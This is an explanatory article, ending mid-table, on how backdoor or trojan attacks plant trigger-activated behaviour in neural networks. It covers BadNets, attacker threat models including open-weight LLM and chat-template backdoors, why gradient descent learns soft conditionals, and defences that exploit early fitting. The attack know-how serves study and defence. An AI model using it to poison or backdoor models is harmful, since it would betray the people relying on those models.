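# How backdoor attacks implant conditional behaviour in trained neural networks

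## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when an attacker's chosen condition is met. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might label signs correctly except when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it, which it labels "speed limit". Someone testing the classifier on ordinary photographs would find nothing wrong. Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

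So far, backdoors are mainly a laboratory subject. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing report of a US intelligence research programme, that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Tests using the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only moderately reassuring, because the detectors miss some backdoors.

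### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, say the brightness of each pixel in an image, enters as a list of numbers, and a series of layers transforms it. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear activation function. In symbols, layer *i* computes

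aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the layer's list of outputs (its activations), Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the biases, and φ is the activation function. The weights and biases together are the parameters, θ, and people often just say "the weights" for all of them. The architecture is the part that someone fixes before training: how many layers, how wide, which φ.

A common φ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron can act as a threshold. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on each of four pixels in the corner of an image, weight 0 everywhere else and a bias of −3, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If all four pixels are fully bright, the neuron outputs 4 − 3 = 1. If three are fully bright and the fourth is dark, it outputs 0. A dark corner gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron contributes nothing on most images.

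The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for classification is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on many small batches of examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a finished model, usually with a much smaller dataset, and it lets people adapt models they could not afford to train from scratch.

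Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, often thousands of numbers long. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network of the sort just described processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, so it is a running total of what the layers have contributed, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities.

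### Trigger, payload and the attacker's objective

The trigger is the input feature that switches the hidden behaviour on. It may be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a style of writing or, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input. The payload is what the model does once triggered. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) separates static payloads, where the model gives every triggered input the same output, from dynamic ones, where it gives a slightly altered version of the right answer. A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker has altered or added, usually with the trigger in it.

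Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes from this rate any test images that already belong to the attacker's target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on the second formula, because it correctly labels the tenth of the images that belong to the target class.

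The attacker wants both numbers high, and one training objective expresses this:

minimise over θ: L_clean(θ) + λ · L_trig(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on ordinary examples with their correct labels, L_trig is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's labels, and λ is the weight on L_trig. Guo and colleagues write the objective without λ, as a plain sum over all training examples, clean and poisoned. In that sum, the weighting depends on how many examples are poisoned. If they make up a fraction α of the data, then λ is α/(1 − α), or one ninth when a tenth of the data is poisoned. An attacker who can only add data therefore adjusts λ by adding more or fewer poisoned examples, while one who runs the training can set λ directly or use a different loss.

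### BadNets

A recurring example in later work comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose networks are tiny by present standards. *BadNets* describes a hypothetical user who lacks the computing power to train a network, sends the design and the data to a contractor, and accepts the trained network if it scores well on a validation set that the contractor has never seen. Because the user has specified the architecture, the contractor cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to fit the whole backdoor into the weights.

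Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random part of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network on originals and copies together. In one version, the attack aimed to make the network misclassify triggered images of one particular digit as another, and they tested all 90 pairs of digits with the single pixel. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the untampered network's, and for some pairs it was lower. For every pair, the attack succeeded on at least 99.91% of triggered images.

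A harder version of the attack relabelled each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. The network still has to recognise the digit, because no single answer is correct for every triggered image. The attack still worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network. Poisoning 10% of the training images was enough. Poisoning a larger share lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones, which is the trade-off that λ controls.

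Gu and colleagues then used photographs of US traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and relabelled those signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
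|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

They describe the averages as comparable to the untampered network's, which is fair for the square and the flower, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. A user who broke the results down by class and had an untampered network for comparison might well have become suspicious. Several later image attacks that Guo and colleagues review lowered clean accuracy by half a point or by no measurable amount.

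The attack also worked at least once outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that slide across the image) responded specifically to the trigger. In the sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A part of a network that responds to the trigger and to little else is a trigger detector. The sign networks' detector still partly worked after the model was reused. A new network that kept those layers and had the rest retrained on clean Swedish signs scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. An untampered network retrained the same way scored 70.2% on the triggered images.

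Geigel (2013) created a neural trojan before BadNets, using a compromised dataset and modified code to encode a malicious payload in a network's weights alongside the data for its intended task. A specific input then caused the system to interpret those data as the payload. This is closer to hiding a program inside a network, and it required altered software. In BadNets, the payload is only a wrong answer, and the software that runs the model can be unmodified. Nearly all later work takes this form.

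### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

BadNets assumes that the attacker controls the whole training run. Many later attacks assume much less control, so comparing two attacks' success rates is not very informative without knowing what each attacker could control.

Some attackers control only part of the training data. *MetaBackdoor* assumes an attacker who can slip a small number of examples into a fine-tuning set but cannot control the training settings or the finished weights. Attackers can sometimes tamper with data without breaking into any system. Some large datasets are hosted across many web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy expired domains and serve altered content to anyone who still downloads from them.

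An attacker who controls the training process can change the data, the labels, the loss and every setting. The contractor in BadNets has this control, and a dishonest employee might too. Other attackers get access to the weights only after training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives as examples a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account, and someone who intercepts the file on its way to the user. An attacker may also alter the architecture, for example by building the trigger into an activation function.

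Backdoor attacks can also involve hardware. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) pointed to the risk of chip companies relying on outside factories, and Abbasi and colleagues describe models prepared so that flipping a single bit in memory activates the backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor in the template file that formats a conversation before a language model reads it. This attack leaves the weights unchanged, so strictly speaking the backdoor is in a file packaged with the network.

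A backdoor attacker does not always need access to the model's inputs later on to put the trigger there. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. The payload appeared on 90.2% of that person's recordings with one model and 97.0% with another, using as little as two minutes of real audio of the target for training. Once such a model is in use, the victim supplies the trigger by talking, and the attacker does nothing further. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is therefore too strong in stating that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

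Among defenders, Guo and colleagues distinguish the person who trains the model from the person who uses it. A trainer can inspect the training data for poisoned examples, but a user who receives a finished model usually has only the model to examine. A user with white-box access can read the weights and activations, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Defenders often have a small set of clean examples as well, but they normally don't know the trigger. Tests on those examples therefore measure only clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve.

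### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Networks that nobody has tampered with can also fail on altered inputs. Adversarial examples are ordinary inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make the model answer wrongly. Gu and colleagues call these "bugs in non-malicious models".

As *Backdoor Learning* (2020) explains, an adversarial attacker needs no access to training but has to compute the change to the input by optimisation, often by querying the finished model many times. A backdoor attacker interferes with training and afterwards needs no such search. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), an adversarial attacker looks for a feature that the model already treats as evidence for a class, while a backdoor attacker adds such a feature to the model.

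Backdoors and adversarial weaknesses can be hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. Some adversarial changes are universal, meaning that one fixed pattern pushes almost any image into the attacker's class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a function π that changes an input x only slightly and for which the model outputs the target class on π(x) with high probability. A universal pattern for an honestly trained model can meet this definition, because the definition doesn't require tampering. The difference is that an attacker implants a backdoor, whereas the honestly trained model has its weakness without any tampering.

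*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* considers why an attacker would plant a pixel-pattern backdoor when a universal adversarial pattern does the same job without any access to training. In that simple case, there is little reason to. But a backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger, such as a Post-it note or somebody's voice, instead of relying on whatever pattern a search finds. The attacker can also keep the backdoor private. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, whereas anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example. The change to the input can also be far smaller, about d^ε for an input with d dimensions and some small ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 compared with 100.

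The overlap makes it harder to inspect a suspect model for backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout their programme because detectors kept flagging ordinary misclassification and adversarial weaknesses as trojans. The test team had to train its models to be accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples so that the planted backdoors would stand out. Even then, some honestly trained models contained shortcuts learned from their data, known in the programme as natural trojans, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

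## Why gradient descent does not produce explicit if-statements

A programmer could write a backdoor as a one-line if-statement that returns the attacker's class when four chosen pixels are bright and otherwise classifies the image as usual. Gradient descent cannot add such a line to a network because it only adjusts existing weights. It also relies on small changes in those weights altering the loss, and a small change almost never alters the result of a hard yes-or-no test.

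### A hard test has no useful gradient

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) expresses every comparison using the step function, which equals 1 when its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Testing whether s is at least c then means computing step(s − c). The step function is flat on either side of its jump at zero, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

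Suppose a program tests whether the summed brightness s of four pixels is at least c = 3.5, and a slightly underexposed photograph of the trigger has s = 3.3. The program misses the trigger, and lowering c to 3.3 would fix this. But lowering c by 0.01 leaves the test false and the loss unchanged, so the gradient for c is zero. The gradient is also zero for an image with s = 4, where the test gives the correct result, so it is the same whether or not c needs to change.

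Averaging over many images doesn't help. The error rate over a large, varied collection does change gradually as c moves, because only a few images at a time switch sides. But training computes a derivative for each example and then averages them, and since each derivative is zero, the average is zero too.

An if-statement combines a test with two branches. Blondel and Roulet write it as

ifelse(π, v₁, v₀) = π · v₁ + (1 − π) · v₀

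where π is the result of the test (1 or 0), v₁ is the output if the test is true and v₀ the output if it is false. The derivative with respect to v₁ is π, and with respect to v₀ it is 1 − π. The branch that the program did not take therefore gets a derivative of zero. In a backdoor of this form, the weights behind the payload would change only on examples where the test already came out true. If the initial test never came out true on the training data, training could change neither the test nor the payload.

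Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, built a small problem to study this. The correct answer was a weighted sum of the inputs, rounded down to the nearest level of a staircase with 55 steps. The model was given the same staircase and had to learn only the weights. Ordinary gradient descent cannot start on this problem because the staircase is flat between its jumps and the gradient there is zero, so they tried several workarounds.

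### Blending the two branches

One way is to replace the step with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The test result, π, can then take any value between 0 and 1, and the formula for the if-statement still works. With π = 0.7, for example, the output is 70% of one branch plus 30% of the other. If p is the input to the test, the derivative of the output with respect to p is σ′(p) · (v₁ − v₀), so the example now affects the test whenever the two branches differ. The drawback is that the program has to evaluate both branches every time.

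With more than two branches, a softmax replaces the hard choice with a soft one by giving each branch a share of the output. Attention in a transformer works this way, using a softmax to set how much each earlier position contributes. Training also uses softmax probabilities at the output, because picking the class with the largest logit is a hard choice with a zero gradient.

For the staircase problem, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced each step with a steep sigmoid. Training was much slower and sometimes failed completely, because a badly chosen starting bias could put the model in a wide region where even the smoothed staircase was nearly flat. They also trained a four-layer ReLU network directly on the examples, without the built-in staircase. It fit the examples reasonably well, with errors around the jumps.

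### Keeping the hard test and substituting a gradient

The straight-through estimator uses the hard test to compute the network's output, but uses the derivative of a smoother function to compute the gradient. In the simplest version, the smoother function is the identity, so training treats the test as if it had slope 1 everywhere. This gave Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues their best results on the staircase, in both accuracy and training time. The evidence that it works there is experimental, because their convergence proof assumes a function whose slope has an upper limit, and a staircase jumps.

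*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) likewise describes the method as a heuristic that works in practice, in this case for training networks with low-precision weights. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some authors use the name "straight-through estimator" for the constant-slope trick, and others use it for an estimator derived for neurons that switch on at random.

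Because the estimator's substitute isn't the real gradient, it can point the wrong way. *AAC* (2026), a paper on route-finding, gives a small example. A program chooses between two options with values 2 and −1, and the goal is to maximise the absolute value of the chosen option, so the first option is better. Let p be the weight on the first option and 1 − p the weight on the second, which makes the blended value 3p − 1. At p = 0.4 the blended value is 0.2, and its absolute value rises at a rate of 3 as p increases. The hard choice, however, picks the second option because its weight is 0.6. The estimator therefore uses the slope of the absolute value at −1, which is −1, and multiplies it by 3, the rate at which the blended value changes with p. The result is −3, so the update lowers p and shifts weight away from the better option.

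Using a sigmoid's derivative as the substitute has a different weakness. In *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), each gate is fully on or fully off when the network runs, and the gradient for the gate's input includes a factor p(1 − p), where p is the underlying probability that the gate is on. When p is 0.9999, that factor is about 0.0001, so training barely changes the gate. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes a sigmoid of adjustable steepness as a compromise between true zero gradients, which would permanently freeze whatever the gate had switched off, and the identity substitute, which adds bias.

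The estimator can also fail when a program combines several tests. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) warns against applying it separately to functions that the program then multiplies together. Suppose a program multiplies four hard tests, one per trigger pixel, to check that all four pixels are bright. The derivative for each test includes the product of the other three results. If two pixels are dark, that product is zero for every test, so the derivatives are zero whatever the substitute slopes are. Applying the estimator to the whole product at once avoids this problem.

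Some networks use hard branching. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) sends each input along one path through a graph of small networks. It trains the routing with a straight-through estimator and a randomised softmax, with a temperature setting that controls how close the softmax comes to a hard choice. Huang designed this branching into the network, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no hard tests between its layers and training doesn't add any.

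### The conditional inside a ReLU

Ordinary networks do contain one kind of if-statement. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, reads a ReLU neuron with input a(x) as the instruction "if a(x) is at least 0 then a(x), else 0". Other conditionals can be assembled from this one. To find the larger of two numbers, a program returns x if x ≥ y and y otherwise. Subtracting y from both branches turns them into x − y and 0, which is what a ReLU computes, and adding y back gives

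max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

With x = 7 and y = 4, this is 3 + 4 = 7. With x = 4 and y = 7, it is 0 + 7 = 7.

A ReLU network can compute a conditional only if the two branches agree at the boundary, because the network's output is a continuous function of its input. It can compute "if x ≥ y then x, else y", since both branches give the same value when x = y, but not "if s ≥ 3.5 then 20, else 0", which jumps from 0 to 20 at s = 3.5. Huybrechs shows how to build fairly general conditionals from several ReLUs when the branches agree. For example, if an earlier layer supplies x and x², and x lies between −1 and 1, then 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − x²) equals x² when x is positive and 0 when it is negative.

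Gradient descent can train a ReLU but not a step because the ReLU's two branches are equal at the boundary. In ReLU(s + b), the bias b sets the threshold and is also part of the neuron's output. Blondel and Roulet show that when a variable affects both the test and the branch, the derivative includes only its effect through the branch. For a ReLU this loses nothing, since moving the boundary causes no jump in the output. An active neuron therefore gets a correct gradient for its threshold, while an inactive one gets zero, as with any untaken branch.

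In practice, continuity does little to limit what a network can compute. The difference ReLU(k(s − c)) − ReLU(k(s − c) − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 as s rises from c to c + 1/k, and stays at 1 after that. Pixel brightness in an ordinary image file comes in steps of 1/255, so with k = 255 the climb fits between two neighbouring values of s. The network then behaves exactly like a jump on every image that such a file can hold. It is harder to say whether training would find those weights.

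### A worked example with four pixels

The neuron from the previous section adds up the brightness of four corner pixels to get s, then outputs ReLU(s − 3). This is a soft version of a logical "and". Blondel and Roulet list max(sum − (K − 1), 0) as one of the continuous replacements for "all of these are true" when there are K values between 0 and 1. With K = 4, this is the neuron's formula.

Suppose the network adds 20 times this output to the logit of the attacker's target class. Suppose also that on one particular image, the logit of the correct class is 5 higher than the target's when the trigger is absent. Call this gap the clean margin. The network switches to the target class when

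20 · ReLU(s − 3) > 5, which means s > 3.25

The full trigger has s = 4 and adds 20, putting the target class 15 ahead. Three bright pixels and a dark one add nothing. But three bright pixels and one at brightness 0.3 give s = 3.3, which adds 6 and puts the target class ahead by 1. This partial trigger is enough to change the answer, but with much lower confidence. The target class gets about 73% of the probability the two classes share.

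The number 3.25 isn't stored anywhere in the weights, and the threshold at which the backdoor changes the answer depends on the image's clean margin. The answer changes above s = 3.05 on an image with a margin of 1, and above s = 3.5 on one with a margin of 10. If the margin is 20 or more, even the full trigger fails. An explicit if-statement would apply the same condition to every image.

An attacker might prefer a cleaner condition, with the detector instead being a sigmoid gate centred at 3.5. Its output is σ(k(s − 3.5)), where k is its steepness. The derivative of the output with respect to s is k · σ · (1 − σ), and the derivative with respect to the threshold is the same with the opposite sign.

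| Steepness k | Output with three pixels bright (s = 3) | Output with the full trigger (s = 4) | Slope at s = 4 | Slope with all four dark (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.447 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The gate with k = 1 is easy to adjust, but it is a poor condition because it barely distinguishes three bright pixels from four. The gate with k = 20 is very nearly an if-statement, but its slope at the full trigger is about 260 times smaller. The slope at the full trigger rises with k until about k = 3, then falls towards zero as the gate approaches a step function. The k = 20 gate has a slope of 5 at its centre, s = 3.5, but it is steeper than the k = 1 gate only when s is within about 0.22 of that point, where few images are likely to fall.

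The size of the weights determines how steep the gate is, so a network can start with a shallow gate and sharpen it during training. But each increase beyond k = 3 makes the next correction at the full trigger smaller, so training is unlikely to end at a perfectly sharp condition.

### Conditions on the parity of many bits

Some conditions are hard to learn even with smooth gates. The standard example is parity, which is whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A backdoor could in principle use parity as its trigger, activating when an odd number of twenty chosen pixels are bright.

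For four random bits, the condition "all four bits are 1" holds in 1 case out of 16. It holds in 1 out of 8 cases when the first bit is 1 and never when the first bit is 0, so each bit is informative by itself. The parity condition, "an odd number of the four bits are 1", holds half the time even if one knows three of the bits. Gradient descent usually builds a solution from partial correlations, but for parity a network gets none until it combines all four bits.

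Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of d bits, labelled random inputs with the parity of that subset, and trained a network with a hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons. A layer of 3d/2 such neurons can compute any of these parities exactly. The task became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

They also proved a bound that explains this. If the network's weights are held fixed and the hidden subset varies over all 2ᵈ possibilities, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The proof uses the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most G/2¹⁵ in size, or about 1/33,000 of G. At d = 100, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁵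 of G. The bound holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks.

Neural networks can learn parity in some cases. The strongest impossibility result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), any such algorithm that learns arbitrary parities needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to full-dataset gradient descent, which uses only averages. The result covers algorithms that must be able to learn any parity without being told which subset of the input bits determines it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the problem isn't hard if the designer knows the subset in advance.

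The data contain enough information to identify the subset. If the labels have no errors, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that solving these equations recovers the subset quickly. Noisy labels make the problem much harder for other algorithms too.

Batch size also affects whether gradient descent can learn parities. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent with noise and full or large batches cannot learn them in a polynomial number of steps, while gradient descent on single examples can if it starts from specially constructed weights. Those weights don't depend on the hidden subset, but they make the network imitate another learning algorithm. The construction is theoretical and is little evidence about training from ordinary random weights, but it disproves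 the blanket claim that gradient-based training can't learn parity.

Gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d, for k of at least 2. Researchers have proved it only under particular assumptions, such as noisy gradient descent on the whole population. Ignoring constants, 784 random bits would require about 800 steps for a parity of two bits, 500 million for four and 3 × 10¹⁴ for six. The error may not improve for a long time during such training, but *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes work by Barak and colleagues in which gradient descent slowly amplifies the relevant inputs throughout this plateau.

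It is less clear what feature of the loss surface obstructs training. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that can also compute parity. They proved that these models have no bad local minima, provided that the weights are the smallest that produce the same function. They found a saddle point instead, where the gradient is zero but a way down exists. For a parity of n bits, moving a small distance r away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times rⁿᐟ²⁺¹. With n = 32 that is r¹⁷, so the surface there is extremely flat. It is not known whether ordinary networks get stuck for the same reason.

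An attacker who poisons data knows which bits matter but has to convey this through examples, so the hardness results are relevant, with two qualifications. First, the results mostly assume uniformly random inputs, whereas a poisoner chooses some of the inputs. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) cites a proof by Daniely and Malach that two-layer networks can learn sparse parities under certain input distributions. Second, an attacker who runs the training can supply extra labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on groups of pictures of lines that sloped up or down, where the answer was the parity of the slopes. As the groups grew, training on the final answer alone stopped making progress, while training that also used the slope of each line was far faster.

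### Building a conditional by hand

None of this limits what a network can represent. Abbe and Sandon cite a standard result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, a network whose size grows at most as T² can compute it too. Huybrechs constructed a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly, using only the kind of comparison in the formula for max(x, y). It has 107 layers and 112 billion parameters, of which only 15.4 million are nonzero. He built it on an old desktop computer in under ten minutes, without training data. Attackers can also set weights by hand in real models, including weights for cryptographic conditions that gradient descent would be very unlikely to learn.

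Hand-written conditionals can work alongside learned components. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cajal, a small programming language whose programs compile to linear neurons. Cajal represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), so an if-statement can be a matrix with the result for "true" in its first column and the result for "false" in its second. If a learned component supplies (0.7, 0.3) instead, the matrix returns a 70–30 blend of the two results, as in Blondel and Roulet's formula, and gradients can pass through it. In one test, the network had to return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The researchers wrote the conditional and left the network to learn to recognise and draw a 1. Networks with such built-in parts learned faster and from less data.

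Most backdoor triggers don't need such help. With the single-pixel trigger in BadNets, the value of one pixel is enough to identify the poisoned images, and the network learned that condition through ordinary training without producing a hard test.

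## How poisoned examples build a trigger detector

The single-pixel trigger in BadNets was easy to learn because every poisoned image pushed the same weight in the same direction. This is simplest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers, where each pixel has one weight leading straight to each class's logit. For a single image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight between a pixel and the target class is

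(p − y) · x

where x is the pixel's brightness, p is the probability that the classifier gives the target class, and y is 1 if the image has the target label and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction.

Suppose there are ten classes and the untrained classifier gives each a probability of 0.1. A batch contains 100 clean images, ten from each class, plus 5 poisoned ones. The trigger pixel is dark in all the clean images, so x = 0 and they have no effect on its weight. Each poisoned image has x = 1 and y = 1 and contributes −0.9, for a total of −4.5, so the weight rises. By contrast, suppose a pixel near the centre is bright in half the clean images of every class. Five clean images from the target class contribute −0.9 each and 45 from the other classes contribute 0.1 each, for a total of zero. Most real pixels carry some information about the class, so the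 contributions from clean images don't cancel exactly, but they still partly offset each other.

In a network with a hidden layer, the weights into and out of a neuron reinforce each other. Suppose a neuron responds slightly to the trigger and slightly raises the target logit. Training on the poisoned images then increases both its incoming weight from the trigger pixel and its outgoing weight to the logit. The gradient for the incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and the gradient for the outgoing weight grows with the neuron's response. Growth therefore speeds up, turning the neuron into a trigger detector, until the network fits the poisoned images and p − y approaches zero.

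A small number of poisoned examples can matter because their gradients can point the same way. The sum of N gradients of equal length is N times as long as one of them if they share a direction, but only about √N times as long if their directions are unrelated. A hundred poisoned gradients that point the same way can therefore match the combined random part of ten thousand clean ones.

### Early fitting

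If poisoned examples change a network's weights in similar ways, the network should learn them early. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10% of the training images with one of nine attacks at a time and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. With every attack, the loss fell faster on the poisoned examples. With six of the nine, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). It fell more slowly with the other three, which were an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled images and two that target the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned examples also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the share of poisoned images was higher.

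Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* that gradients from poisoned examples add up while those from clean examples partly cancel, but they didn't measure how well the gradients from different poisoned examples agree. They instead measured competition between two paths by adding a two-layer shortcut from the input to the final classifier, alongside the main network, and averaging the two outputs. In the first few epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main network and a lower clean accuracy.

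They also compared the gradients reaching the logits of each path. The gradients were nearly identical in size and direction at the start. Within six epochs, the shortcut's gradient on poisoned examples was more than 20 times as large as the main network's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for two other attacks. On clean examples the ratio stayed at about 1. So a simple path can very quickly dominate learning on the poisoned examples. The design probably favoured this result somewhat, because the shortcut included an attention component meant to pick out triggers.

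### Defences that use early fitting

Li and colleagues found that discarding the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work as a defence. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so they can still succeed if the defence misses a few. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples have a low loss too.

One defence first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples. During the early epochs, whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), training pushes the loss back up. This holds most clean examples near 0.5, while many poisoned ones drop below it because their loss is falling so fast. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it uses gradient descent on the other 99% and gradient ascent on the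 isolated examples, so that the network unlearns their labels. Because the poisoned examples share a trigger and a target class, unlearning a few of them weakens the backdoor for all of them. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned.

Zhu and colleagues used their shortcut as a defence. During training, additional loss terms push the features and predictions of the shortcut and the main network apart, so that the backdoor stays in the shortcut, which they delete after training. Without these terms, the main network eventually learned the BadNets trigger too, and the attack success rate was 99.9%.

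They tested both defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The WaNet attack slightly warps the image, and the Dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image.

| Defence | BadNets success (%) | WaNet success (%) | Dynamic success (%) | Average success, ten attacks (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
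| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.7 | 19.9 | 94.2 | 28.2 | 83.7 |
| Decoy shortcut | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 93.4 |

Li and colleagues had reported success rates close to chance for ten attacks, including Dynamic, so their method seems to depend heavily on the setting. The people who ran this comparison also designed the winning defence. Their shortcut is similarly sensitive to its design. In a smaller network, a shortcut with two blocks of layers held the success rates of WaNet and Dynamic to about 1%. With one block, three blocks, or two blocks without the attention component, the success rate was 80–82% for WaNet and 65–88% for Dynamic. BadNets failed with every version. Early fitting is therefore a good guide to simple, fixed triggers, but defences that rely on it need careful tuning for complicated ones.

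### The quadratic neuron

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a model simple enough to solve on paper, which helps show exactly what poisoned data do to the weights. The data are a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own average. The attacker takes a fraction q of one class (the source), shifts those points by a fixed trigger, and labels them as the other class (the target).

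Suppose the trigger is at right angles to the difference between the classes, and the data are scaled so that the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Then only two coordinates matter: s, which separates the classes, and t, which measures the trigger.

| Cloud | Share of the data | Centre (s, t) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | (1 − q)/2 | (S, 0) | +1 |
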